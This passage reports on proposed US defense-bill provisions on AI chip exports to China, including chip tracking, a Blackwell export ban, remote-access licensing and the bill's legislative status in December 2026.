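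Tracking is unlikely to replace licensing soon, given the other measures in the bill. McGuire said the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and have Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips. Another measure would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. A company could therefore face new tracking duties, more licensing and closer political control at once. The US government may later loosen its rules for well-monitored chips, but so far supporters of tracking can promise exporters only that Commerce will consider it.

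Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the bill's chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 9, 2026, the bill was not law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow. It would then need the president's signature.
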